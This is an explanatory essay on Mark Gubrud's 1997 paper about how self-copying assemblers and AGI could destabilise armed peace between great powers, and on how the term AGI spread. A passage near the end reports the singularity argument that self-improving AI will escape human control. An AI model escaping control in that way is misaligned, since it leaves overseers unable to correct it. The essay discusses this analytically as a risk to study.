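# Mark Gubrud's "Nanotechnology and International Security" (1997) and its warning of an AGI arms race

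## What was the 1997 paper, and what was it arguing against?

The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* in 1997 for a nanotechnology conference in Palo Alto, California. He considered how relations between the great powers would change if factories could copy themselves, or if computers could take over the work of human brains in industry and war. He argued that powers of roughly equal strength could then no longer keep an armed peace. The paper also contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who put the phrase on the cover of a book in 2005, recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he heard of Gubrud's use only some years later.

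### The author and the conference

Gubrud was writing about military strategy in 1997 as a graduate student in the physics department at the University of Maryland. He did experimental work at low temperatures and very small scales, according to his contributor's page at The New Atlantis, a magazine on technology and society. He finished his doctorate in 2010, according to a 2013 biography from ASU College of Law, and only afterwards took a post in Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

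The Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology ran from November 5 to 8, 1997, at the Hyatt hotel in Palo Alto, according to its organizer, the nonprofit Foresight Institute. AFCEA, a defense-electronics association, describes the institute's mission as preparing society for advanced technologies, above all molecular nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler, whom the trade site Nanotechnology Now calls the father of the field, co-founded the institute. Gubrud based his account of the technology on two of Drexler's books, published in 1986 and 1992.

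About 325 people attended the conference, Pescovitz reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Most of them were there for chemistry and physics. In the program, Foresight Institute's *Talks and Posters*, Gubrud's paper is listed between a poster on semiconductor manufacturing and another on imaging conductive pathways under a microscope. Hardly anything else on the list touches on society, apart from a talk on regulatory risks and a poster on what nanotechnology would mean for managerial accountants. Gubrud's contribution was probably a poster, since both the abstract and the program describe it as one, although the heading of the full text calls it a draft for a talk. The Foresight Institute put the accepted papers on the web, and Gubrud's is still there.

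The topic was less unusual for this audience than the program suggests. Kosal (2010) notes that Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had spoken on "Nanotechnology and Global Security" at the previous conference in 1995. A race for the technology was also a familiar idea. In *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book, Drexler and his co-writers had imagined Japan leading in molecular manufacturing and a resentful Europe setting out to overtake it. Bringing AI into a paper on nanotechnology was not odd either. According to *Nanotech and AI*, a later post on the institute's blog, people at Foresight meetings had been arguing since the first conference about which of the two would arrive first and whether one would speed up the other.

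### Assemblers and molecular manufacturing

Today, "nanotechnology" usually means almost any material or device with features between 1 and 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Gubrud uses the word for something much narrower and more ambitious, which Drexler's readers call molecular manufacturing. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) explains that this is roughly the same thing as atomically precise manufacturing.

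Its central idea is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where they should go. Chemists normally mix substances and rely on collisions to bring the molecules together, whereas an assembler would hold a molecule, move it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, let it bond there, and fetch the next one. With the right instructions and raw material, it could build a great many things, including another assembler.

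This copying makes the scheme practical. A machine that handles one atom at a time would take far too long to make anything large enough to see, so production on a useful scale requires vast numbers of machines, and the easiest way to get them is to have the first ones build the rest. Size matters for the same reason. Richard Smalley, the chemist and Nobel laureate who gave the keynote address, explained to Pescovitz that billions of assemblers fit into a coffee cup if each occupies a cubic micron (a cube a thousandth of a millimeter across). If each takes up a cubic centimeter, the cup holds so few of these slow machines that they would need years to make anything.

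Nobody has built an assembler. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible. People at the conference were more hopeful. Zyvex, a Texas company founded in April 1997 with less than $20 million, planned to have an assembler in under ten years. Smalley doubted that the enthusiasts understood how hard this would be. His "fat fingers" objection was that the fingers of an atom-placing robot are made of atoms, so they cannot be smaller than the atoms they handle. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom that sticks to the finger will not come off where it should. A chemical reaction also involves the new atom's neighbors. With some twenty atoms close by, each free to move in three directions, the robot would have to control about sixty motions at once. Smalley did not think this ruled out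 every such machine, and he suggested that a catalyst or an enzyme at the fingertip might do the chemistry.

Gubrud was more cautious than Zyvex. He wrote that no country was ahead in 1997, since nobody had started racing and "no one is even close". He thought success within a few decades would take a program costing billions of dollars. He also argued that advanced AI could create much the same military dangers without assemblers, so Smalley's objections, if they are right, remove a large part of his argument but not all of it.

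### The one-sided revolution

In the mid-1990s, the United States had no military equal. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, and earlier that year an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait within weeks. The Pentagon credited new equipment: guided long-range munitions, stealth aircraft, night vision, satellite reconnaissance, and computers for intelligence and supply. Together these were supposed to amount to a "revolution in military affairs" that would let the United States count on quick victories with little loss of life.

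*Joint Vision 2010*, a 1996 pamphlet on future doctrine, carried the idea forward. Gubrud thought it sketchy, and quotes phrases such as "dominant battlespace awareness" and "Full Spectrum Dominance" that it used to describe how American forces would prevail in every kind of operation, up to the most intense. Planners were also warning at the time of "global peer competitors", states that might challenge the United States on equal terms sometime between 2005 and 2025.

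These two expectations are hard to reconcile, and much of Gubrud's case against the doctrine rests on that conflict. A peer is a state with roughly the same capabilities as your own, but in the battles described in the planning literature, as he reads it, only the American side has the good weapons. The war against Iraq could not show what happens when both sides have them, because Iraq was not a peer. It was heavily armed, but the coalition outnumbered it, its technology was a generation behind, it had few resources of its own, and no ally came to its aid. Gubrud concludes that the victory "provides no clue" to what would happen if the same arsenal met a force of about the same quality. That is a little too strong, since the war did show that the new weapons worked, though only under what he calls nearly ideal conditions.

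Gubrud attributed this to an old habit among people who daydream about superweapons. They assume that the weapon will work without problems and that the enemy will do what they expect, rather than strike at their weakest point, find a cheap countermeasure or build the same weapon. His example is the cartoons of the 1980s in which Soviet missiles flew up to meet the American interceptors, as if the two sides were playing "a friendly game of catch".

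Gubrud doubted that the United States could count on keeping the military lead it held in 1997, which he thought owed more to money and motive than to know-how. By his reckoning, the country was spending nearly as much on its military as the rest of the world combined, and other countries saw no reason to take on such a burden. He put the American lead in the industrial technology behind the weapons at a few years at most, and he doubted even that. He expected other states to keep replacing their equipment with current technology, though perhaps slowly.

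Gubrud expected a lead in molecular manufacturing to be even harder to keep. He argued that the cost of developing the technology rises steeply the earlier a country wants it. A country would have to pay enormously to be a few years ahead, while one that could never afford a Manhattan Project might develop it not long afterwards at a fraction of the price. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the likely leaders, with Russia, China, India and Israel among those that would join in. He also thought nuclear weapons would protect countries that fell behind for a good while, because he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even if they had much better weapons.

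In August 1997, Nicholas Bostrom, now better known as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote on a mailing list that it was very dubious to assume that the first power with nanotechnology would not win dominion over the world. Mark Grant (1997) replied by rewriting Bostrom's sentence to be about nuclear weapons in 1937, and then about gunpowder in 1337. Gubrud's view is closer to Grant's, and the history of the atomic bomb gives it some support, since the American monopoly lasted four years. But Gubrud found it very plausible that a country with a *sufficient* lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. He just thought it implausible that anyone would ever have such a lead. Rivals would still fear it and arm to prevent it, and he called this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

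### Two kinds of stability

Gubrud asked whether rivals of roughly equal strength could stay armed and at peace. To answer this, he borrowed two concepts that Cold War strategists had developed for nuclear weapons.

Arms-race stability concerns the building of weapons. A race is unstable if a state has reason to think that pulling ahead of its rival, in numbers or in the next generation of technology, will give it a significant advantage. It is stable if the rival will simply match any extra effort and a small lead barely changes the balance of power. In a stable race, a state can misjudge its rival slightly without serious harm, so it has no pressing reason to build for the worst case.

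Crisis stability concerns the use of weapons, or steps toward it, once a confrontation has begun. A crisis is unstable if one side can gain a significant advantage in any fighting that follows by moving first, whether that means mobilizing, advancing its forces, seizing an objective or attacking outright. It is stable if the other side can respond in a way that cancels that advantage.

A situation can have one kind of stability without the other. Two states might keep to an agreed limit of a hundred missiles each but leave them all in the open, where a surprise attack would destroy them. These states are not in an arms race, but in a crisis each has a strong reason to fire first. The danger in both kinds of instability is preemption, which means acting first because one expects the rival to do so, through either an attack or a sudden buildup.

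### The warning from 1949 to 1962

Gubrud's historical example is the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis. He presents this period as a possible warning of what the arrival of assemblers would be like. In his account, new technology undermined both kinds of stability.

The Soviet bomb set off an all-out American arms buildup, along with what Gubrud describes as paranoia and widespread repression of dissent at home. Through the 1950s, American forces stood ready to launch a massive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union first if a major war looked inevitable, even after the Soviet Union could clearly strike back. The most dangerous period began at the end of the decade, when intercontinental ballistic missiles arrived. They cut warning times from the hours a bomber needed to only minutes, so planners on each side had to consider an attack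 on their air and missile bases that would destroy everything before it could launch. A side that expected such an attack had a reason to strike first.

Gubrud uses warning time to explain why a few dozen missiles in Cuba seemed worth a direct military challenge to Moscow. Intermediate-range missiles stationed that close cut the warning time further, and American missiles in Turkey did the same to the Soviet Union, so the settlement removed both. He adds that the Soviet commander in Cuba had standing orders to answer an American assault with tactical nuclear weapons, and that Kennedy's top military advisers were urging such an assault. Gubrud thought that both governments would in all likelihood have taken the first nuclear explosion as the signal for general war, and both had plans to strike preemptively in that event.

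After 1962 the arsenals kept growing for decades and the missiles became more accurate, but the confrontation became less precarious because hardly anyone still believed that a nuclear war could be won. Each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so more warheads added little and striking first offered no worthwhile advantage. This decline in danger matters as much to Gubrud's argument as the crisis itself. The worst moment came while the technology was changing fast and neither side yet understood its implications.

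The nuclear arms race is a single case that ended without a war, so it is weak evidence for what would happen in another arms race. A more hopeful reader could point out that two hostile powers got through a revolution in weaponry and reached a stable balance. Gubrud replies that they came within a few accidents or bad decisions of catastrophe, and that the balance depended on a peculiarity of nuclear weapons, which destroy so much that nobody can hope to win.

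He expected the next revolution to remove that footing. Self-copying factories, or a war industry that AI runs without human help, would make deterrence obsolete because rivals of about equal strength would feel compelled to arm first and then, with their forces in close contact at sea and in space, to strike first. The danger would be greatest while the technologies were still emerging, with several powers in the race and little time to make decisions. He thought the only lasting way out was for states to stop confronting one another with separate armed forces and build a common system of international security.

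## Why would molecular manufacturing make armed peace unstable?

Gubrud expected the race to begin before anyone had an assembler. In 1997 universities and companies in many countries shared the relevant research, and he thought skepticism would keep it modest as long as no threat pushed a government into a crash program. Once self-copying assemblers looked about five years' work away, he expected governments to step in to coordinate and speed up what industry was already doing. Because latecomers could catch up cheaply, several powers would develop assemblers at about the same time, each afraid that another might get far enough ahead to disarm it.

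He also thought these powers would not stay lightly armed for long. A country with assemblers could repeatedly double its arsenal at very little cost, and most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he calls it very unlikely that states would keep their arsenals several orders of magnitude smaller than what they could cheaply build. One state would arm a little, perhaps cautiously, and the others would notice and do the same.

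Gubrud's own account of nuclear weapons counts against his case for a race. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union could each have built several times as many warheads without intolerable strain, and that none of the five declared nuclear powers was building anywhere near its potential in 1997. Umbrello and Baum similarly object that only ten of some 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, that only two ran an open-ended race, and that routine upgrades of military technology generally do not cause wars. Gubrud explains that nobody had a reason to build more warheads. There would be a reason to build more conventional weapons if the larger force could destroy the smaller one and survive, so his case depends on whether a lead in numbers would be worth having.

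### What the powers would quarrel over

Gubrud thought separate armed forces within reach of each other were enough to bring rivals into confrontation, even without a grievance. But he expected plenty of grievances. If every country can make what it needs from local materials, trade shrinks, and countries lose a strong common interest in a stable world. Wage labor also disappears, leaving city populations without work or any prospect of getting ahead. He feared that demagogues would exploit this in the richer countries, and that poorer ones, no longer able to sell their labor or raw materials, would become clients of whichever power gave them the technology.

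Gubrud considered territory that nobody owns the most serious source of dispute. Within a few years of the first assemblers, countries could mine and build on a large scale in the oceans, Antarctica and space. Some would want to divide these places fairly, and others would claim whatever they reached first. He thought this was the one issue likely to turn even friendly democracies against each other.

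Local production should remove some old reasons for war, such as dependence on imported oil, but Gubrud argues that the arms race itself would give even countries with ample material at home a reason to fight over the seabed. Once each side has turned the matter and energy it can spare into weapons, it can grow further only by taking more from elsewhere, and unclaimed regions are the obvious source.

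### Fifteen minutes

Gubrud supposed that an assembler system might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. He gives no derivation, but the figure probably comes from Drexler's 1986 book, which he cites. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce Drexler's estimate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler added up the parts of a replicator, got less than 150 million atoms, and allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, a machine would place a billion in a thousand seconds, or a little under seventeen minutes. Doubling at that rate, one replicator would become more than 68 billion in ten hours.

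If two rivals use equally fast replicators, the one that starts later is behind by a factor of two for every replication time it has lost. A delay *d* with replication time *T* gives the leader an advantage of 2^(*d*/*T*) to 1. If replication takes 15 minutes, an hour's delay gives the leader a 16 to 1 advantage, and growing from one gram to a billion tonnes takes about 50 doublings, or 12.5 hours. These calculations are illustrations and do not appear in Gubrud's paper, but they agree with his estimate that a complete buildup might take as little as a day.

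The table shows two such rivals. Each starts with one gram, but the second starts an hour after the first. Each runs out of resources after 50 doublings.

| Hours since the leader began | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 tonne | 66 kilograms | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 million tonnes | 69,000 tonnes | 16 to 1 |
| 12.5 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 70 million tonnes | 16 to 1 |
| 13 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 280 million tonnes | 4 to 1 |
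| 13.5 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1 to 1 |

For most of the first day the advantage is useless, because neither side has made enough to fight with. It becomes useful in the last few hours of growth and is gone an hour after the leader hits its limit. The short duration of the lead makes matters worse, because a leader who means to use it has to do so almost at once, and the rival knows this. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might assure the success of a surprise attack. He imagined a weaker state starting its buildup in secret and then, once discovered, feeling compelled to strike before the lead was gone. He also imagined an established power attacking a fast-growing newcomer for fear of being overtaken.

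Small differences in technology would matter as much as a late start. If one side's replicators took fourteen minutes to double instead of fifteen, its stock would be almost twelve times as large as its rival's after 12.5 hours, even if both sides started at the same moment. A hidden stock of assemblers would also give one side a lead, since starting from a kilogram instead of a gram saves ten doublings, or two and a half hours. Gubrud considered exactly matched rivals unrealistic for this sort of reason.

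### Whether anything could grow that fast

The fifteen-minute figure assumes a machine that may be impossible to build. Smalley's objections concern the placing of single atoms, and if they hold, the replicator cannot exist. Umbrello and Baum point to ribosomes, which assemble proteins from coded instructions in living cells, and to microscopes that can push single atoms into place. Both show that precise assembly is possible in some form, but neither is close to a general-purpose factory. Bacteria are the best evidence for the speed. The fastest double in fifteen to twenty minutes, according to Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, but they do so only on certain foods and under suitable conditions, and they produce only more bacteria. Recent work on fast industrial growth does not rely on assemblers. *The AI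 industrial explosion part 4*, a study of how quickly an automated economy could build its own power supply, sets atomically precise manufacturing aside as speculative.

Even if the machines work, they still need energy. Freitas uses Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, for designs that make no special effort to save energy. At that rate, the last doubling on the way to a billion tonnes would draw about 56 million gigawatts for a quarter of an hour. That is about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and more than four thousand times what humanity was using in 1998, based on the totals for both in Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999).

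With the whole world's 1998 energy supply, a single country could keep doubling for about nine hours, until it had roughly 100,000 tonnes, about the weight of one large aircraft carrier. It would then add some ten million tonnes a day at a steady rate, reaching a billion tonnes in three months. That is still extremely fast armament, but steady growth greatly weakens Gubrud's argument, because a rival who started an hour late would be behind by only an hour's production, or about 4 percent after a day of steady growth.

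There are ways around the limit. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might reduce the energy needed a thousandfold, although Freitas knew of no design that could do it. Replicators could also build solar collectors before weapons, which would lengthen the doubling time but keep the growth exponential. Waste heat would be the next obstacle. In a study of runaway replicators that consume the biosphere, Freitas calculated the total mass at which they would have to slow down to keep the Earth's average surface temperature at 27°C. Rescaled to a fifteen-minute replication time, his result is about half a billion tonnes for the whole planet. Gubrud did say that the race would slow down as matter and energy ran short, and that early systems would be slower and need special facilities, but he seems to have underestimated how soon energy would become a constraint.

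The argument holds for any doubling time that is short compared with the time a rival takes to notice and respond, even if it is longer than fifteen minutes. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the physicist Damon Binder estimates that a self-replicating economy with free labor would double about once a year. At that rate, an hour's delay wouldn't matter, and a rival would fall behind by 16 to 1 only after a four-year delay. Governments can detect and answer a buildup that slow, so the pressure to act first would be much weaker, although Binder too thinks that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back.

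### Striking first

Gubrud's second danger would remain even if the buildup left both sides equally strong. He expected their forces to mix wherever no border separated them, above all in the oceans and in Earth orbit. Each side would try to capture samples of the other's machines, block its claims and test its reactions, so there would be skirmishes before any war.

In such a mixture, the average distance between opposing machines is inversely proportional to the cube root of their number, because they fill a volume. A thousandfold increase therefore brings them ten times closer. A billion one-kilogram craft spread evenly through the world's oceans would be about 1.1 kilometers apart. A trillion of them, the billion tonnes of the earlier example, would be about 110 meters apart. A weapon that travels at 100 meters a second would cross the first distance in about eleven seconds and the second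 in about one.

An attacker could send a coded order shortly beforehand to make every machine fire at its nearest enemy at the same instant. The defender could program its machines to hit back automatically, but no warning can travel faster than light, and processing and relaying it takes more time. Because the whole fleet would be under attack at once, a warning from a neighboring machine would come too late to be of much use. If the first salvo destroyed three-quarters of the defender's force, an even match would become four to one, the same advantage as a half-hour head start in production.

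The advantage of striking first depends on the weapons. A computer can do a lot in a second, so a machine that detects an incoming projectile could fire back before it is hit. Both fleets might then be destroyed, and the attacker would gain little. Gubrud's argument is stronger in orbit, where he expected beam weapons that strike at or near the speed of light, giving the victim no warning. It may also be stronger under water than the slow weapons there suggest, because seawater blocks most radio signals and warnings would have to travel as sound. He offers no model of such a battle, so the size of the first-strike advantage remains a guess.

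During the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles steadied the balance because nobody could find them, so their owners could wait out a crisis. Gubrud argued that nothing as large as a Trident submarine could hide among swarms of tiny sensors. With a trillion craft in the ocean, the submarine would be longer than the gap between neighboring machines. He made an exception for water from which a state can keep the sensors out, so a country might hold its submarines in defended seas close to home.

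On land, warning time shrinks to minutes but does not approach zero, because missiles at a border must still fly to their targets. Distant settlements in space would eventually be out of reach of a sudden attack, but Gubrud thought this would come too late to help. He also thought that anyone who tried to escape there and take a large share of the territory might be attacked first.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

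All of this assumes that the fear of nuclear retaliation no longer keeps the peace. Gubrud gave three reasons why that fear might weaken if arsenals stayed small. Assemblers could build deep, scattered shelters for an entire population, perhaps within days, and the transport to evacuate cities in a few hours. They could build interceptors in almost any number. They could also make sabotage devices the size of small insects, which would enter a rival's territory and quietly disable its weapons or swarm over them at a set time. Countries usually tolerate spying in peacetime, so a state that found such devices would not know whether it had caught spies or was already under attack.

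The interceptors have the hardest task. One warhead that gets through can destroy a city, and a warhead can be set to explode when an interceptor reaches it, which opens a gap for the warheads behind it. Gubrud therefore relied on a combination of measures. Interceptors thin out the attack, shelters reduce the damage the remaining warheads can do, and sabotage or a first strike leaves fewer to launch. He thought an advanced power could use this combination to disarm even the United States of 1997 without suffering for it. But he acknowledged that such scenarios are flawed because one side has raced ahead while the other has done nothing.

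A country that was falling behind could build more warheads. If a defense stops 99 of every 100, ten warheads get through from an arsenal of 1,000 and a thousand from an arsenal of 100,000. Gubrud estimated that about 125,000 warheads had been built since 1945 and that the stockpile peaked at close to 50,000 in the mid-1980s. His peak figure is probably too low, since later estimates are usually above 60,000, but a higher figure supports his point that large arsenals are affordable. He thought that with conventional manufacturing, China or India could reach tens of thousands within about ten years, and a country with American resources could reach hundreds of thousands. With assemblers, millions would be possible. He also expected weapons designed to spread intense radioactivity over whole regions, because radiation damages tiny machines as well as living things.

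A state without assemblers needs a decade to expand its nuclear arsenal, while a rival that has them might need only days to build its defenses. A cautious government would have to start long before the threat was real, so the expectation of molecular manufacturing could itself set off a nuclear buildup. Umbrello and Baum expect roughly the opposite, arguing that cheap precision weapons would let states deter each other without nuclear arms and would make disarmament easier. That seems plausible while defenses are weak, but much less so for a state that sees its rival building shelters for its whole population.

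Gubrud concludes that deterrence will become obsolete, which is inconsistent with what he says earlier in the paper. There he grants that nuclear weapons in large numbers "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" to anything likely to bring on their use, and doubts only whether commanders would stay calm with so many exposed forces in contact. He suggests that a commander might hope to confine a war to the sea and to orbit, leaving the homelands alone. His reasoning therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that deterrence might still prevent attacks on the homelands but fail to prevent a war that starts somewhere else.

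### One winner or several rivals

Bostrom doubted that there would be several rivals for long. He made his case in August 1997, some months before Gubrud's paper, in a discussion of runaway self-copying machines on the Extropians list, a forum for people with high hopes for future technology. Bostrom answered Grant's comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons by arguing that a stronger nanotechnology power could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair its own losses. Two days later he added that this could happen even if progress were gradual, because a single step might give such a large military advantage that whoever took it first would win easily.

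Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, took a position between the two. He thought that a world with three or four such powers might be about as stable as the world of 1997, adjusted for the chance that a first strike would succeed, but that a world with more than a hundred would be doomed.

Gubrud's own figures support Bostrom's view. If a full buildup takes a day, a power that gets assemblers a month before its rivals can complete many buildups before they start one. Powers that got assemblers "more or less simultaneously", which for Gubrud could mean a few years apart, would therefore be nowhere near parity. Gubrud saw this difficulty, but he expected nuclear weapons to protect the others while they caught up. He also thought the leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to start a war against a large country that had not provoked them, even one without nuclear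 weapons.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an economic version of the dispute and what a lasting lead would require. Two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, so a leader pulls away only if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Even then, the leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with its trading partners, and would have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. Gubrud made the same point about latecomers in 1997. But copying takes time, and it protects a country only if the leader doesn't act before that country catches up.

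In September, Bostrom (1997) suggested in *Goo prophylaxis* that people on the list nearly agreed that, ethics aside, a power able to eliminate its competitors would gain more than it lost by doing so. Gubrud's expectation of several armed rivals depends heavily on the ethics Bostrom left aside, because the leading power's government would have to decide not to eliminate its rivals during the years when it could win.

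## What did Gubrud mean by artificial general intelligence, and how did the phrase spread?

Molecular manufacturing depends on a machine that nobody has built and that may be impossible. Gubrud thought computers that could do the work of human brains could create much the same danger without it. He discussed this possibility in a late section of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which contains the definition of artificial general intelligence that people now remember the paper for.

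### The definition

Gubrud defines artificial general intelligence as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". These systems must also be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and to stand in for people "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

The requirement about complexity and speed doesn't fit well with the other two. A computer much simpler than a brain might run a factory well, and Gubrud later writes that what matters is whether the systems can replace human brains. The comparison with the brain is probably his guess at how complex and fast a computer would have to be to do the work. He expected computers to match brains at equal cost within a few decades, a forecast he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

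General knowledge set these systems apart from the AI of the time. Gubrud wanted a phrase that nobody would confuse with expert systems, according to Steven Levy's profile of him in WIRED, *The Man Who Invented AGI* (October 2025). An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules, such as rules for diagnosing blood infections. It is useless outside that field and gains new knowledge only when a programmer adds a rule.

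The clause about industrial and military operations connects the definition to Gubrud's subject. His examples are running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle, all of which a state needs to do to arm itself and fight. The systems do not have to resemble a brain, be "conscious" (the quotation marks are his) or have any ability their work doesn't require. A government could therefore have AGI in Gubrud's sense even if philosophers still disagreed about whether its computers had minds.

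Gubrud leaves open whether one system must be able to do all of these jobs. His argument works either way, because a country with separate programs for its mines and its aircraft would depend on people just as little as a country with one program for both. He also says little about the physical skills robots would need. He thought the one thing always missing from stories of robot soldiers was a general replacement for the brain, so he probably underestimated how hard it is to build a robot that can repair a pump.

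### People as the limit on arming

Gubrud argued that people, not materials or technology, determine how much a country can produce and how large a war it can fight. He thought people had also limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Even engineers who are convinced that the enemy will attack unless they work around the clock get tired, make mistakes and go home. People also resist being sent into senseless wars or paying for futile arms races.

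Gubrud believed that a computer that could think only as well as a person would already be more useful than a person. It would need no breaks and would have direct access to fast calculation, databases, and automated workshops for building and testing prototypes. Its components would pass signals about a million times faster than neurons.

An artificial general intelligence could also be copied, whereas a human engineer takes about twenty years to raise and train. A country that wanted another million weapons engineers could have the equivalent in ten months if its factories made 100,000 suitable computers a month, and every copy would know as much as the best one.

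The Cold War supports only part of this. Both superpowers could have built far more warheads than they did, so a shortage of people did not limit the number. His point is more convincing for designing new weapons, which took large teams of specialists years.

Leaders need some consent to arm and fight, because soldiers can mutiny, workers can strike and voters can remove a government. Gubrud foresaw a war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance". That would make war easier to start, even for a government in no hurry to arm. He assumes here, without giving a reason, that the machines will obey.

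### AI without assemblers

Gubrud wrote that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" as molecular manufacturing. He reasoned that a fully automated production system is by definition able to copy itself. This is true only if the automation covers the whole supply chain. A car plant without workers cannot build another car plant, but an automated economy that includes mines, power stations, chip factories and construction machines could copy itself. Gubrud conceded that such a system would probably do so much more slowly than assemblers would.

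That concession matters a great deal because the value of a head start depends on how quickly capacity doubles. If automated factories double their capacity in a year, as Damon Binder estimates, a rival that starts a month late faces an opponent with about 6 percent more capacity (2^(1/12) times its own). A six-month delay gives the leader 41 percent more. The leader reaches three to one, the sort of imbalance Gubrud thought might guarantee a successful surprise attack, only if the rival starts 19 months late. With the fifteen-minute replicators of his main argument, a delay of only 24 minutes would be enough.

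The danger of a first strike would also build up slowly, because a thousandfold increase in the machines crowded together at sea and in orbit takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. A nuclear power that felt threatened would have the decade it needs to enlarge its arsenal. As far as production goes, AI without assemblers leads to a very fast arms race, but a country would not lose it because of a few hours' delay.

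If governments still felt compelled to race, the pressure would have to come from something faster than manufacturing, which might be weapons design. If AI engineers worked twenty times as fast as human ones, a month's lead would be worth twenty months of human work on the next missile. Building and testing the missile would still take time. But there is almost no such delay when the weapon is software, such as a program that breaks into enemy networks or coordinates drones the country already owns.

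AI might also improve quickly by doing its own research. If the combined ability of a country's AI systems doubled every month, a rival three months behind would be at an eight-to-one disadvantage. That growth might not last, because discoveries can get harder to make and the research may need more computers, which come from the slow factories. While it lasted, rivals would find it hard to measure, because satellites can photograph mines and power stations but can't show how capable a program is. Governments would therefore have to arm against whatever lead they feared.

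Gubrud's claim holds if AI or military software can improve within weeks, but not if the race is mainly about building more hardware. He did not work out this distinction in 1997.

### Both technologies at once

The worst case Gubrud could think of was for assemblers and AGI to arrive together, or for assemblers to arrive when the software for AGI already existed. He expected products built from assembled parts to be the most complicated machines ever designed, and AI of human ability could greatly shorten the time needed to design them. The assemblers could in turn build computers with far more components, which might suddenly make the AI much more intelligent than people.

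He therefore preferred assemblers to come early, so that the world might have time to get used to factories that copy themselves. If they came late, he thought, the step from the first working machine to full deployment would more likely be too fast to control. So far, AI has advanced a long way and nobody has built an assembler, which is the order he considered worse.

The same feedback appears in the "technological singularity", an idea Gubrud took from a 1993 essay by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. AI systems as capable as human engineers could help improve AI, the better systems could improve it faster, and progress might accelerate until people could no longer predict or understand it. Gubrud reported the argument that machines will then inevitably escape human control, or that people will have to become something beyond human to keep up. He did not try to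 refute it, and thought the most people could do was set good conditions beforehand.

Gubrud found a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself" even more frightening than one beyond human control. He compared this prospect to the tidal force near a black hole, where gravity pulls so much harder on the near end of a falling object than on the far end that the object is torn apart. He expected accelerating progress to pull apart countries, and classes within countries, in a similar way.

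The faster two economies grow, the larger the gap a one-year lag creates between them. If both grow by 3 percent a year, the one that is a year behind is about 3 percent smaller. If both double every year, the leader is twice as large, and if both double every month, it is 4,096 times as large. The strain becomes severe long before growth is infinite, and Gubrud made the same point about the singularity.

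Gubrud doesn't really show that technology divided between rival states is worse than technology nobody can control. A single uncontrollable system might kill everyone without any war, and rival systems might restrain each other. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, because a government afraid of losing a race has a reason to hand decisions to machines before it knows whether it can trust them. Gubrud may have prioritized the division between states because governments could do something about it in 1997.

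### From "Real AI" to AGI

The phrase attracted little notice in 1997. Five years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build machines with broad, human-level abilities, and Goertzel was having trouble choosing a title.

The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it would annoy people who worked on specialized programs, and he was applying machine learning to genetic data at the time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but the philosopher John Searle had already used that name for the claim that machines can have minds. The name also implied that other AI was weak, which didn't seem to fit the chess computer Deep Blue.

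Goertzel asked friends for ideas by email, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Part of the appeal was the link to the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Another contributor, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. Goertzel recalled in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, an extract from a 2020 interview, that the group rejected it because of how the abbreviation would sound in English. He felt the chosen phrase lacked pizazz, but nobody had a better one.

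Gubrud and the group around Goertzel came to the phrase "artificial general intelligence" from different concerns. Gubrud had been thinking about what would happen if states no longer needed people to arm and fight. Goertzel's group wanted to revive the ambition of building thinking machines, which most of the field had dropped. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building such machines in the 1990s risked being taken for "a nutcase".

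### Conflicting accounts of the credit

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who wrote a chapter for the book, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the term together. TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad* also credits the group. Goertzel named Legg alone in his August 2011 blog post and again in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2020 he was no longer sure whether it had been Legg or Voss. His earlier recollections are probably more reliable. They are also consistent with Voss's account, since Legg could have proposed the phrase and all three could have agreed to use it.

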